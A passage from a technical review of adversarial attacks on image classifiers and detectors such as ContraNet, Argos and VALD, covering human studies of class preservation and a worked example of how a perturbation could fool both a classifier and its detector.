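2. An explanation of common edits, followed by six pairs of images. Participants had to pick out the edited image in at least five pairs.
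3. The rating task, with 106 images shown one at a time. Fifty were unaltered, fifty came from the attack and six were attention checks. Participants rated each on a five-point scale from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). Failing two attention checks disqualified them.

Of the 128 people invited for SemanticAdv, 17 failed the colour test, 16 failed the comprehension check, 5 failed the attention checks and 16 dropped out for other reasons, which left 74.

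The researchers used an equivalence test because an ordinary significance test could have found no difference between real and altered images simply because the study was too small. Under the equivalence test, the two count as equivalent only if the data rule out a difference of more than 0.2 points in either direction. The researchers based this tolerance on simulations with the colour attacks. Across 50 million random groups of 50 participants per attack, the average rating of real photographs differed from its overall value by at most about 0.19.

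| Attack | Photographs on which it fooled the network | Mean rating, real | Mean rating, altered | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | 14.2% | 0.92 | −1.06 | 1.98 |
| cAdv | 30.8% | 0.92 | −1.67 | 2.59 |
| NCF | 92.2% | 1.03 | −1.69 | 2.72 |
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | 1.00 | −1.39 | 2.39 |
| AdvPP | 8.1% | 0.59 | −0.52 | 1.11 |
| ACA | 42.8% | 0.72 | −1.16 | 1.87 |

All six attacks failed the equivalence test. Failing doesn't by itself prove a difference, but these gaps are five to fourteen times the tolerance of 0.2, so the exact tolerance hardly matters. AdvPP came closest to passing, partly because its participants also trusted the real photographs less. A seventh attack, designed to work against networks it had no access to, also failed, with a similar gap of 1.01. It fooled the network on only 3.6% of the photographs.

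These participants had just learned what edits look like, were searching for them, and saw an altered image about half the time. Someone glancing at a single photograph would probably notice less. The researchers also suggest that, because the network was robust, some attacks may have made stronger changes than the original papers show.

They then gave the rating task to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which accepts images. It gave negative ratings to 89% to 95% of the altered images from the three colour attacks and DiffAttack, but to only 61% of those from ACA and 29% from AdvPP. It rated 96% of the real photographs as real. Rating a full set of images with GPT-4o costs about $5, compared with about £215 for a study with people. This makes it a cheap way to screen out obvious edits, but it missed most of the subtlest ones.

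### Whether the six attacks preserved the class

The participants never said what the images showed. The published instructions and rating scale cover only editing, so the study defines semantic preservation but doesn't measure it. The researchers used corrected ImageNet labels to check the original photographs, but assumed the labels still applied to the altered ones.

That assumption is easier to accept for NCF than for ACA. NCF covers images in conspicuous colours and received the lowest rating, but recolouring leaves an object's outline in place. ACA received a better rating, but the researchers describe its outputs as new images that only vaguely resemble the originals, usually with the main object drawn abstractly. NCF may therefore have preserved the class more often than ACA, even though people found it more obvious.

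Four other networks were about 99% accurate on the original photographs. On the NCF images, three of them still gave the original label 85% to 92% of the time, and the fourth 66%. On the ACA images, all four fell to between 27% and 36%. This drop could reflect either a shared weakness or a change of class, as with the digits of Li and colleagues that fooled two classifiers at once. The *SCOOTER* images are public, so other researchers could find out which by asking people to label them.

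### Studies that asked people for the class

Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018) measured both properties in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*. Their attack uses a GAN to generate a particular digit, such as an "8", and searches the GAN's random input codes for one whose image the classifier misreads. There is no original image, so there is no perturbation to measure, and whether the image shows the right digit depends on the GAN.

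Five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, labelled each image, and the majority vote decided its true class. Workers could also answer "N/A" if an image wasn't legitimate or belonged to no class. On ordinary MNIST digits, the majority vote matched the known label 99.6% of the time.

For each of two certified MNIST classifiers, the researchers generated 10,000 images that fooled it. People saw the intended digit in 86.6% of the images for one classifier and 88.8% for the other. When the targets were adversarially trained networks, people saw the intended class in 85.2% of the MNIST images, 84.2% of the images of house numbers and 91.1% of the images of faces, which were labelled male or female.

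Pass rates varied widely by digit. About 97% of the intended "8"s passed, but only 48% of the intended "1"s did for one certified classifier and 57% for the other. These rates are based on the majority vote of five workers, who all chose the same label for only about half of the images.

In a separate test, workers saw a generated digit beside a real one and had to pick the generated one. They were right 76.8% of the time for digits generated to fool one certified classifier and 78.2% for the other, compared with 50% for guessing. People could therefore usually tell that the images were artificial, even though most of the images kept the intended class. Pixel attacks strong enough to fool the same classifiers about as often were easier to spot, with workers right 92.9% and 87.6% of the time.

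Class preservation was higher still in *Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2019), which used StyleGAN, a GAN that generates realistic photographs. Three workers labelled each of 4,800 images from ten kinds of scene and two kinds of object. The majority chose the original class for 99.7% of images with altered fine detail and 98.7% of those with altered style, which changes an image more coarsely. In a separate real-or-fake test, the adversarial images scored less than four percentage points below unaltered StyleGAN images. This difference measures the realism lost to the attack, but not any lost in generating the original images. *Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training* (2021) reports the same experiment, so it adds no independent evidence.

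*Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (2019) counts an attack as successful only if the classifier gives the target label and people still see the intended class. It tests realism separately, by asking workers to find the generated image among ten.

The human study in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples* (Zhao, Dua and Singh, 2017) is sometimes cited alongside these, but it did not test which class people saw. The attack finds the GAN code of an existing image and looks for the nearest code that changes the classifier's answer. In a pilot study, they attacked two classifiers with each of 20 MNIST digits and collected 13 responses per question. Participants judged whether the adversarial images looked handwritten and which of the two was closer to the original. A "3" that had become a neat "8" could still be judged handwritten.

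Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they implicitly assume small latent changes keep the class, and that some of their larger changes seem to alter it. In their photographs, for example, the attack sometimes made a classifier answer "tower" instead of "church" by narrowing the building or turning a tree into a tower. "Tower" may be a reasonable answer for an image that now contains one.

### Mistakes by the generator that look like successful attacks

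Even if a generator nearly always draws the intended class, its mistakes can make up a large share of an attack's apparent successes, because the attack keeps only the images whose predicted class differs from the intended one. Suppose a generator draws 10,000 digits, 100 of them show the wrong digit, and the classifier labels those 100 correctly. If the classifier mislabels 2% of the other 9,900, it makes 198 real errors. The attack then has 298 apparent successes, and about a third of them are the generator's mistakes. If the classifier mislabels only 0.5%, it makes about 50 real errors, and two thirds of the apparent successes are the generator's mistakes.

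Better classifiers should therefore make the problem worse, and two human studies suggest that they do. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (2022) cites Riccio and Tonella's finding that generated images that caused errors were more likely to be invalid when the system under test was of high quality. In the pilot by Zhao and colleagues, participants judged that the images looked handwritten in 88% of responses when the targeted classifier had 90% accuracy, and in 71% when it had 99% accuracy. Neither result directly measures whether the images changed class.

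Song and colleagues offer a theoretical argument for trusting the generator. The generator turns a short code into a large image, while the classifier turns a large image into a few scores. They show that, among random linear functions, those with few inputs and many outputs tend to be less sensitive to small changes. They believe this carries over to neural networks but haven't proved it. If it does, a small change to the code is more likely to mislead the classifier than the generator. Their overall figures of 84% to 91% support this, but the argument doesn't guarantee anything about a particular image or class, as the results for "1" show.

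### Why automated scores are a weak substitute

Researchers often replace human judges with automated measures that compare altered images with real ones. Eight of these measures, taken together, ranked NCF best of the six attacks, although people gave it the lowest rating in *SCOOTER*. One of the eight, the Fréchet distance, compares the statistics of two sets of images. The NCF set covered about 2,700 of the 2,966 photographs and the AdvPP set only about 240, which may explain part of NCF's advantage.

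Scores that compare each altered image with its original did little better. The researchers compared 15 of them with people's judgments using rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The most consistent score, TOPIQ, reached 0.46 for SemanticAdv but only 0.13 for NCF and −0.06 for cAdv. SSIM, which both Wang, Chen and colleagues and Li and colleagues used to check their images, was the worst of the 15 for SemanticAdv, at 0.07.

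Even a score that predicted these ratings perfectly would only measure how edited an image looks. Tools that check whether an image resembles the training data also ignore its class, so a well-drawn "6" passes even if the attacker asked for a "5". A second classifier does check the class, but *AT-GAN* (2019) points out that the images it accepts may not look realistic to people. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) rejected automated checks of resemblance because they overlook the label. It instead recruited 364 people and had two of them examine each image and either name its class or mark it as invalid.

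## How detectors check an image against its label

A classifier in everyday use can't wait for people to label each image it receives. A detector therefore needs a check that a computer can run without knowing the true class. Published detectors use three kinds of check, often in combination:

- An off-manifold detector checks whether the image is close to natural data, whatever label the classifier gave it.
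- An image-label detector checks whether the image looks like the class that the classifier predicted.
- A stability detector checks whether the model's reading of the image survives mild changes, such as blurring or cropping.

Image-label detectors and stability detectors both check semantic consistency. The table shows what an ideal version of each check would find for four images. A "no" is a reason to reject the image.

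| Image and predicted label | Close to natural data? | Looks like the predicted class? | Reading survives mild changes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda with faint noise, labelled "panda" | No | Yes | Yes |
| Panda with faint noise, labelled "wombat" | No | No | Usually no |
| Unaltered but oddly written "5", labelled "6" | Yes | No | Often yes |
| "5" altered into a natural-looking "6", labelled "6" | Yes | Yes | Yes |

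Only the image-label check gives a "no" exactly when the classifier is wrong.

A perfect check of whether an image matches its label would also be a perfect classifier, because one could try every label on an image and keep the one that passes. Real detectors are trained models that make mistakes, like the classifiers they protect.

### Distance from natural images

MagNet, a defence that Meng and Chen published in 2017, includes an off-manifold detector. It uses an autoencoder trained on clean images, which should reconstruct natural images well and other images less well. The detector computes the reconstruction error ‖x − dec(enc(x))‖ for an image x and rejects the image if the error exceeds a threshold.

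This works only if a perturbation raises the error noticeably above that of clean images. That is doubtful for photographs, because the autoencoder that Shamir and colleagues used on CIFAR-10 had an average error 26 times the size of a typical perturbation.

Yang, Gao and colleagues, in *What You See is Not What the Network Infers* (2022), tested MagNet on three datasets at a false-positive rate of 5%. They used PGD, a standard attack that takes repeated gradient steps while limiting the size of the perturbation. MagNet detected 100% of the attacks on MNIST, 76.7% on CIFAR-10 and 44.3% on GTSRB, a collection of photographs of German traffic signs. These figures may not reflect reconstruction error alone, because MagNet also has a stability check that compares the classifier's probabilities for the image and its reconstruction.

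An off-manifold detector can also use a single statistic of natural images instead of a learned model. Yang, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *MixDefense*, built one as the first layer of a two-layer defence. It measures noise in three steps:

1. At each pixel, it measures how far the red, green and blue values differ from their average. This suppresses shapes and brightness but keeps speckles of coloured noise.
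2. A filter then amplifies differences between neighbouring pixels.
3. The detector sorts the results into a histogram and computes the variance of the bar heights.

In a clean image, most values are near zero, so one bar of the histogram is much taller than the others. With 100 pixels and four bars, the heights might be 85, 5, 5 and 5, which have a variance of 1,200. Noise spreads the values out, so the heights might become 40, 20, 20 and 20, which have a variance of 75. The detector rejects images whose histograms are too flat.

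The researchers chose the threshold using images with random noise, so they didn't need examples of real attacks. On an equal mix of clean and attacked images, the noise layer was right at least 97% of the time when the perturbations were large. It did poorly on small perturbations, which barely change the histogram, and MixDefense uses its second layer to detect those.

Purification uses a model of natural images to repair an image instead of rejecting it. MagNet can pass its autoencoder's reconstruction to the classifier, and Defense-GAN replaces the image with the closest one a GAN can produce. A designer can also train a variational autoencoder and a classifier together on a shared latent code, adjust each incoming image until it is plausible under the autoencoder, and then classify the result.

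All these methods address the off-manifold question, since they move the image towards natural data without checking the original label. Yang and colleagues note that purification works poorly against large perturbations and can lower accuracy on clean images because it alters those too.

### Redrawing the image under its predicted label

A successful attack makes an image conflict with its label, but it's hard to compare a picture with a word directly. ContraNet, the detector that Yang and colleagues introduced in 2022, turns the label into a second picture and compares the two.

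1. The classifier gives the image x a label y.
2. An encoder compresses x into a code, which is meant to keep low-level features such as colours and textures. For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 pixel values, the code has 80 numbers.
3. A generator redraws the image from the code and the predicted label: x′ = G(E(x), y). The code supplies the colours and textures, and the label determines what the picture shows.
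4. Three comparisons decide whether to accept the image. If any of them fails, ContraNet rejects it.

The three comparisons work differently:

- **Learned comparison.** Two networks extract features from the original and the redrawing, and a third decides whether they match. In training, an image and its redrawing under the correct label count as a match, while an image and its redrawing under a wrong label count as a mismatch.
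- **Structural similarity.** SSIM compares the two pictures directly, without any training.
- **Realism.** Another network examines only the redrawing and its label. A label that conflicts with the code tends to produce a distorted picture, and this network learns to recognise such pictures.

Yang and colleagues illustrate the idea with a traffic sign for vehicles over 3.5 tonnes, which shows a lorry inside a red ring. Suppose the classifier labels a clean photograph of this sign correctly. The encoder records the red ring, the pale centre and the background colours. Given the correct label, the generator draws a lorry inside a red ring. The two pictures match and the redrawing looks realistic, so the system returns the label.

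Suppose an attacker adds faint noise to the image and the classifier labels it "speed limit 80". The sign still looks the same, so the code should change little. But the generator draws the number 80 inside the red ring. The learned comparison should detect a mismatch between the lorry and the number, and ContraNet rejects the image. SSIM might miss the difference because the ring and the background are still similar.

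If the noise fails to change the classifier's answer, the generator draws a lorry again and ContraNet should accept the image.

ContraNet works only if the generator follows the label. If the code contained enough detail to redraw the lorry, the generator could ignore the label "speed limit 80" and reproduce the original sign, leaving no mismatch to detect. To discourage this, ContraNet keeps the code small and uses the label to adjust the generator at many depths. But its training objective does not remove class information from the code, unlike that of the autoencoder by Wang, Chen and colleagues, where a second network was trained to predict the digit. The evidence that the redrawings follow the label is a set of sample images in which the same photograph turns into different signs or objects as the label changes.

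### Results against attacks that ignore ContraNet

Yang and colleagues first tested ContraNet against attackers who knew everything about the classifier but didn't know that a detector existed. The table gives the share of attacks that ContraNet detected, at a false-positive rate of 5% except in the last column. BIM is similar to PGD, while C&W and EAD search for a small perturbation that still fools the classifier.

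| Attack | MNIST | Traffic signs | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, 3% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 100% | 97.8% | 92.6% | 83.6% |
| BIM | 100% | 97.8% | 93.6% | 83.5% |
| EAD | 94.6% | 99.1% | 89.1% | 77.0% |
| C&W | 99.9% | 99.1% | 92.5% | 81.5% |

On CIFAR-10, ContraNet outperformed the four other detectors tested. MagNet, for example, caught only 63.8% of BIM attacks. But lowering the false-positive rate from 5% to 3% roughly doubled the number of attacks ContraNet missed.

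The figures are also uncertain by a few percentage points. With a detection rate of 92.6%, at most 7.4% of PGD attacks should get past both the classifier and the detector, but the share is 9.4% according to the paper's separate measure of overall robustness. There are similar gaps for the other three attacks on CIFAR-10.

Yang and colleagues describe ContraNet as independent of the type of attack, but they trained its learned comparison partly on images attacked with PGD. The PGD results, and to a lesser extent the BIM results, therefore don't show how it handles unfamiliar attacks. EAD and C&W are better tests, and ContraNet still detected about nine in ten of those attacks on CIFAR-10.

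### The cost on clean images

The paper reports that accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images was 95.50% without ContraNet and 92.02% with it. The two figures measure slightly different things. The second counts an image as correct if the classifier labels it correctly and ContraNet accepts it, or if the classifier mislabels it and ContraNet rejects it, even though the user gets no answer when an image is rejected.

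Suppose the classifier labels 9,550 of 10,000 clean images correctly and 450 wrongly. If ContraNet rejects 500 of the images, a score of 92.02% means it rejects 424 correct answers and 76 wrong ones. Users would then receive a correct answer for 9,126 images, or 91.3%.

In this calculation, ContraNet catches only 76 of the classifier's 450 ordinary mistakes, or 17%, compared with about 90% of the attacks. An ideal image-label check would catch both. The gap may arise because an accurate classifier's mistakes tend to involve ambiguous photographs that resemble the predicted class. ContraNet may also have learned to detect traces of the attacks.

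Results with less accurate classifiers support the first explanation. Yang and colleagues added ContraNet to four adversarially trained networks. One of these labelled 85.28% of clean images correctly, and the combined score with ContraNet was 91.73%. To raise the score by 6.45 points, ContraNet must have rejected at least 645 of the network's 1,472 mistakes per 10,000 images, or 44%. A weaker classifier probably makes more obvious mistakes, which are easier to catch.

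ContraNet also helped these networks against AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, again aimed only at the classifier. The same network's accuracy rose from 57.1% to 85.0%, with rejected attacks counted as correct.

The paper also shows some of ContraNet's errors. The clean images it wrongly rejected were often degraded and hard even for people to recognise. Many of the attacked images it accepted looked close to the class the classifier had predicted. If people agreed with that class, ContraNet would have been right to accept these images. Yang and colleagues judged this from selected images and didn't ask people to label them.

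Similar classes are a problem for ContraNet. ImageNet has more than a hundred dog breeds, for example, and redrawing a photograph as one breed or another may produce nearly the same picture. To avoid this problem in a test on larger photographs, the researchers merged similar ImageNet classes into ten broad ones. ContraNet then detected 93% to 96% of the attacks at a false-positive rate of 5%.

According to the paper's figures, checking a CIFAR-10 image with ContraNet takes about 17 times as much computation as classifying it with the network that ContraNet protects. For large photographs, a defender can save computation by shrinking the image before passing it to ContraNet, while the classifier still uses the full version. Yang and colleagues tried this with a detector trained mostly on CIFAR-10 and larger photographs of similar objects, and it detected 87% to 88% of the attacks.

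### Why ContraNet needs three comparisons

Yang and colleagues tested the three comparisons separately by attacking CIFAR-10 images with PGD at L-infinity budgets of up to 0.5. The table above shows results for PGD, BIM and C&W at a budget of 8/255, or about 0.03.

The learned comparison caught more than 90% of the attacks by itself when perturbations were small, between 0.03 and 0.07. Its performance fell sharply when they exceeded 0.1.

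This is surprising if the learned comparison measures whether two pictures show the same thing, because adding noise to a photograph of a cat doesn't make it look more like a lorry. Yang and colleagues explain that strong noise destroys some of the image's content and that the network wasn't trained on such distorted images. The comparison is thus reliable only for images like those it was trained on.

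The realism check helped most between 0.1 and 0.2. It never receives the original image, so noise can affect it only through the code and the predicted label.

SSIM helped detect the largest perturbations, but only when the researchers allowed more false positives. At a false-positive rate of 5%, it caught hardly any attacks. At 8%, it caught about 40% of those with a perturbation budget of 0.2 and 80% of those with a budget of 0.5. A strict SSIM threshold would also reject many clean images, because their redrawings are imperfect too.

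The second layer of MixDefense is an early version of ContraNet that uses only a learned comparison. This layer was right at least 85% of the time on mixtures of clean images and images with small perturbations. The noise layer covers the large perturbations that the learned comparison handles badly. The later ContraNet replaces the noise layer with SSIM and the realism check, so it has no direct test for noise.

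### Redrawing parts of the image

*Two Souls in an Adversarial Image* (Kiani, Awan and colleagues, 2021) presents Argos, a detector that redraws the image in parts. It uses PixelCNN++, a generative model that draws an image row by row, predicting each pixel from the pixels already drawn and a class label.

For a 32-by-32 image, Argos produces four new pictures, which the researchers call views. It makes each of the first three by redrawing a different quarter of the original (rows 9 to 16, 17 to 24 or 25 to 32) and keeping the rest. The fourth combines the three redrawn quarters, so only the top eight rows come from the original.

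If the predicted label is correct, the new rows should continue the picture naturally. If it's wrong, the generator has to complete the picture from visible rows and a label that don't match. In one example, a classifier misread a "go straight" sign as "go straight or turn right", and one of the views looked like a blend of the two signs.

Argos computes four scores:

- the distance between the classifier's internal features for the original and for the combined view
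- the differences between the classifier's label probabilities for the original and for each view
- the probability that the generative model assigns to the original image
- the probability of the classifier's internal features, given the predicted label

Argos mainly checks the image against its label, because it generates every view conditioned on the predicted label, although the name "multi-view" suggests a stability detector. It also uses the probability of the original image as an off-manifold check. The probability of the internal features combines both checks, since it measures whether the features are normal for the predicted class.

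Two more models turn these scores into a decision. One learns from clean images and examples of two attacks, while the other learns only from clean images and detects unusual combinations of scores. Argos rejects an image unless the models' combined confidence that it is clean is high enough.

Argos caught 80.7% of attacks on average at a false-positive rate of 5%. That average covers three datasets and all the attacks tested, including one designed with knowledge of the detector. Two earlier detectors caught fewer. PixelDefend, which relies on the probability of the image, caught 67.4%, and I-Defender, which relies on the probability of the internal features, caught 37.7%. Redrawing the image therefore seems to add useful information.

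The size of the perturbation still mattered. The next table shows the whole system's accuracy on attacked images, counting rejected images as correct. DeepFool makes very small changes, while this version of PGD has a budget of 16/255. Restricted ImageNet is a version of ImageNet with 16 broad classes.

| Dataset | DeepFool | PGD, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 92.1% | 88.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 59.3% | 98.7% |
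| Restricted ImageNet | 42.0% | 82.9% |

A wrong label conflicts with the picture just as much when the noise is faint. If Argos relied only on that conflict, it should detect DeepFool's fainter perturbations at least as well as PGD's. It does so on traffic signs, which are easier to redraw because they vary little within a class and have simple backgrounds. On the other two datasets it does worse against DeepFool, so its success there apparently depends partly on detecting the perturbation.

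### Whether the reading survives a mild change

A stability detector makes small changes to the image, runs the classifier again, and rejects the image if the label changes. It needs neither a model of natural images nor a picture of the predicted class. An attacker usually tunes a perturbation to the exact pixels of one image, so blurring or compressing the image may disrupt the perturbation while leaving the object recognisable. For example, the detector rejects a perturbed image of a panda if the classifier labels it "wombat" before blurring and "panda" afterwards.

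Feature Squeezing, which Xu, Evans and Qi published in 2018, compares the classifier's outputs for the original image and for simplified versions of it. In the ContraNet tests, at a false-positive rate of 5%, it caught 94.4% of BIM attacks on traffic signs but only 50.4% of those on CIFAR-10.

Stability checks also suit models that don't choose from a fixed list of labels. A large vision-language model answers a written request about an image in text, for example with a caption. An attacker might make it describe an image of a dog with a frisbee as a red fire hydrant. ContraNet and Argos need a class label to redraw the image, and a free-form caption doesn't provide one.

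Kadvil, Fares and Tal (2026), in *VALD*, defend such models with a quick check followed by a slower one.

1. The detector makes ten altered copies of the image by cropping, blurring, compressing or masking some pixels.
2. The model's image encoder turns the original and each copy into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. If the copies' embeddings are similar enough to the original's on average, the detector accepts the image. The researchers set the threshold so that about 95% of clean images pass.
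3. If the image fails, the model writes a caption for the original and for each copy. The detector measures how similar each caption is to all the others, which gives every caption a similarity profile. If any two profiles differ too much, the detector treats the image as attacked.
4. A separate language model then merges the captions, keeping what most of them agree on.

If every caption for an attacked photograph of a stop sign mentioned the sign but only one mentioned parked cars, the merged caption would keep the sign and drop the cars.

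Kadvil and colleagues tested VALD with three models and three attacks, none of which they designed to evade it. It detected 91% to nearly 100% of the attacked images and wrongly flagged 4% to 7% of the clean ones. They report that the attacks it missed usually changed the caption only slightly. Most clean images need only the quick check and take 1.9 seconds each in total, compared with 1.8 seconds for captioning without a defence. An image that goes through every stage takes 22.9 seconds.

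The model's readings of the copies can agree and still be wrong. In one case, the researchers added heavy noise to a photograph of two motorcycles. The model mistakenly identified a third motorcycle in most of the altered copies, and the merged caption described three.

An attack can also produce a misreading that survives a particular change to the image. M-Attack, one of the three attacks, crops images when it computes the perturbation. Kadvil and colleagues ran a version of VALD that used only crops and scored the resulting captions by their similarity to captions written by people. Against M-Attack, this version scored 0.359, almost the same as the 0.360 without any defence. With the full mixture of changes, the score rose to 0.673, compared with 0.723 on clean images. Variety therefore matters, because a stability detector can only expose a misreading that at least one of its changes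 disrupts.

### Comparing an image with many descriptions

*Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) combines off-manifold and stability checks. It uses models like CLIP, which turn images and text into embeddings that can be compared directly. These models classify an image by finding the class description (such as "a photo of a ship") whose embedding is most similar to the image's.

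The detector compares the image with a separate set of general descriptions in seven categories. The resulting list of similarities is the image's response profile. The detector examines this profile in several ways:

- It summarises how strongly the image matches each category and whether a few categories dominate.
- It measures how far the responses in the two strongest categories lie from those of clean images, allowing for how much clean responses normally vary.
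- It checks whether descriptions with similar meanings get similar responses.
- It makes weak changes to the image and measures how much the embedding and the profile change.

The detector links each description to its nearest neighbours in meaning and adds up the squared differences between the image's responses to linked descriptions, giving closer links more weight. For example, a clean image might produce responses of 0.30 and 0.28 to two linked descriptions, which contributes 0.02² = 0.0004 before weighting. If an attack lowers the second response to 0.10, the contribution rises to 0.2² = 0.04, a hundred times as much. An attack that raises the score of a wrong class may disturb the responses to related descriptions in this way.

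A small neural network combines these measurements into a single score. It learns from clean and attacked images, while the vision-language model stays unchanged. Vashagh and Razavi-Far report that the detector performs well on attacks absent from its training data, though it does best on attacks included in it.

Most of the detector's measurements test whether an image's profile resembles those of clean images, which is an off-manifold check made on the model's responses instead of on pixels. The detector also makes weak changes to the image to check whether the profile is stable. It doesn't check whether the text descriptions fit the picture, and it can't check whether the predicted label is correct because it never receives that label. It could therefore flag an unusual but correctly labelled photograph and pass a mislabelled image whose profile is ordinary and stable.

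## Why an off-manifold image might pass a semantic check

Most attacks on an ordinary classifier push an image off the data manifold without visibly changing what it shows. A semantic-consistency detector examines what an image shows, so it might miss these attacks, depending on what it compares the content with and whether it identifies the content correctly.

### The argument from unchanged content

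Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. An off-manifold perturbation leaves an image's visible content alone.
2. A detector of semantic change responds only to visible content.
3. The detector therefore responds to the perturbed image as it would to the original, and stays silent.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but off-manifold perturbations don't always preserve the true class. A grey bar across the top of a "1" can take the image off the manifold, and people may read the result as a "7". The argument covers only perturbations that preserve the class, such as faint noise.

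An off-manifold image that keeps its true class can pass a check that compares an image's content before and after the change. Suppose a picture agency keeps its originals and wants to know whether a copy still shows the same thing. An attacker adds noise to a photograph of a panda, and a classifier labels the copy "wombat". The check finds a panda in both pictures and passes the copy. This is the right result for a test of class preservation, but the check can't detect the classifier's mistake because it doesn't use the classifier's label.

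A detector deployed with a classifier rarely has the original image, so it can only compare the image it receives with the predicted label. An adversarial image that would pass a comparison with its original can fail this one, because image-label detectors look for mismatches such as a picture of a panda labeled "wombat". Kiani and colleagues designed Argos on the hypothesis that visually unchanged content conflicts with the wrong label. Yang and colleagues derive the same conflict from the attacker's two aims, which are to change the classifier's answer and to keep the image looking like its source.

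Unchanged content therefore works against the attacker. In *MixDefense*, Yang and colleagues add that the contradiction between an image's content and its predicted label becomes more evident as the perturbation gets smaller. That should hold for a detector that identifies content perfectly, but Argos was worse at detecting smaller perturbations on two of its three datasets.

### Errors in the detector's own reading

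A real detector has no direct access to what people see. It uses neural networks that compute features from pixels, which opens a stronger route for the attacker:

1. The detector's networks learned to read content from natural images and images close to them.
2. Their training constrains their reading of such images but says little about images elsewhere.
3. A perturbation that leaves the manifold can therefore change their reading while people see no change.
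4. If the new reading fits the wrong label, the detector accepts the image.

This shows only that the detector can fail. It also relies on the assumption that detectors fit the data on the manifold and perform badly off it, which Xiao and colleagues describe for classifiers.

*Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) proves that this weakness exists for two-layer classifiers when the data lie in a flat subspace, but it leaves the case of a curved manifold open. Applying the result to a detector is an inference beyond the proof, because a detector such as ContraNet contains deeper networks and was trained partly on attacked images.

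The same work shows that starting from smaller random weights, or penalising large weights during training, makes these two-layer networks more robust to off-manifold perturbations. A detector's designer could try either method.

Yang and colleagues' explanation of why classifiers fail also seems to apply to their detector, ContraNet. A classifier learns from a limited set of images how to turn many pixels into a few features, which leaves loopholes where nearly identical images get very different features. They argue that earlier defences fail because nobody can find and close every loophole, and that ContraNet is harder to evade because it compares pictures instead.

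But ContraNet's learned comparison first turns both pictures into features, using networks that also learned from limited data, as did its encoder. An attacker may find weaknesses in any of these networks. SSIM needs no training, but it adds little at ContraNet's usual threshold.

The generator may also produce a faithful redrawing from a wrong label. *MixDefense* (Yang et al.) predicts an unfaithful one because the generator never saw such pairs of image and label in training. For the same reason, its training doesn't determine what it will draw for them.

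A comparison network can also miss differences that people see, as the excessively invariant networks of Jacobsen and colleagues did. It might, for example, match a photograph of a lorry sign to a redrawn speed limit sign. Tramèr and colleagues cite a finding that such failures are hard to find in the internal features of networks trained to resist attacks. Using these networks for the comparison might help, though this is also an inference.

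### A worked example with two coordinates

We can see both routes by adding a detector to the earlier two-pixel example. The pixels are x₁ and x₂, and natural images lie at (1, 0) for the positive class and (−1, 0) for the negative class, so all the data lie on the line x₂ = 0. The content is x₁, and the classifier uses the sign of x₁ + 10x₂, which is the earlier rule multiplied by ten.

As before, an attacker moves (1, 0) to (1, −0.2), a point 0.2 from the data. The classifier computes 1 − 2 = −1 and labels the image "negative", but the content is still 1 and the true class is still positive. An ideal generator given the label "negative" produces (−1, 0), which is √(2² + 0.2²) ≈ 2.01 away from the attacked image.

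A before-and-after check finds no change in content, so it doesn't flag the image. An ideal image-label detector measures a distance of 2.01 under the wrong label and 0.2 under the right one, so any threshold between the two lets it reject the attack.

Now suppose the detector has learned to estimate content as x₁ + 6x₂. On natural images, x₂ is zero and the estimate is correct, so no test on those images would reveal the extra term. For the attacked image, the estimate is 1 − 1.2 = −0.2. This negative value agrees with the classifier, so the detector accepts the wrong label.

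Whether the image passes also depends on the size of the perturbation. If the attacker stops at (1, −0.11), the classifier already outputs "negative", but the detector computes 1 − 0.66 = 0.34 and rejects the image. An attack that stops as soon as the label flips may therefore fail where a slightly larger perturbation would succeed, even if the attacker doesn't know about the detector.

Which way a detector errs matters as much as whether it errs. The next table compares three detectors that make no errors on natural images.

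| How the detector reads content | Reading of (1, 0) | Reading of (1, −0.2) | Decision when the label is "negative" |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 1 | Reject |
| x₁ + 6x₂ | 1 | −0.2 | Accept |
| x₁ − 6x₂ | 1 | 2.2 | Reject |

The detector that reads x₁ − 6x₂ also misreads off-manifold images, but its error opposes the classifier's. Lowering x₂ fools the classifier and makes the detector more confident that the image is positive. In fact, x₁ is a weighted average of the two models' scores:

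x₁ = (6/16)(x₁ + 10x₂) + (10/16)(x₁ − 6x₂).

If both scores are negative, x₁ must be negative too. An attacker can get past this pair of models only by changing the true class.

Such exact opposition is unlikely in real images, which have thousands of unused directions. Suppose a third coordinate is also zero in all natural images, and the detector measures content as x₁ + 6x₃. The attacker can move the image to (1, −0.11, −0.17). The classifier's score is then −0.1 and the detector's reading is −0.02, so the detector accepts the wrong label. The perturbation has an L2 norm of about 0.2, roughly twice that needed to fool the classifier alone. When the classifier's and detector's errors are unrelated, the attacker needs a larger perturbation, but the attack is still possible.

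### ContraNet's dilemma for the attacker

Yang and colleagues argue that an attacker who knows about ContraNet faces a dilemma. If the image keeps its original content, ContraNet detects that the content contradicts the predicted label. To remove the contradiction, the attacker has to make the image look like the predicted class, but then the label is correct and the attack has failed, which they call "self-defeat".

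In the earlier traffic-sign example, the attacker would have to replace the lorry with an 80, and a driver would then also read the sign as a speed limit.

*DARCCC* (Frosst, Sabour and Hinton, 2018) used this idea before ContraNet. Its detector uses a capsule network, a classifier that describes each class with its own group of numbers for properties such as position and slant. A second network redraws the image from the numbers for the predicted class. The detector rejects the image if its L2 distance from the redrawing exceeds a threshold.

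They then attacked it with a search that also reduced this distance. Several of the resulting house-number images looked like the attacker's target digit. In tests on clothing pictures, the attacks on the capsule network looked like the target class, but those on two conventional networks with similar detectors did not. These images all fooled the classifier, but the detector may have caught some of them, so they don't show how often the dilemma holds for undetected attacks.

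### The premise that the dilemma needs

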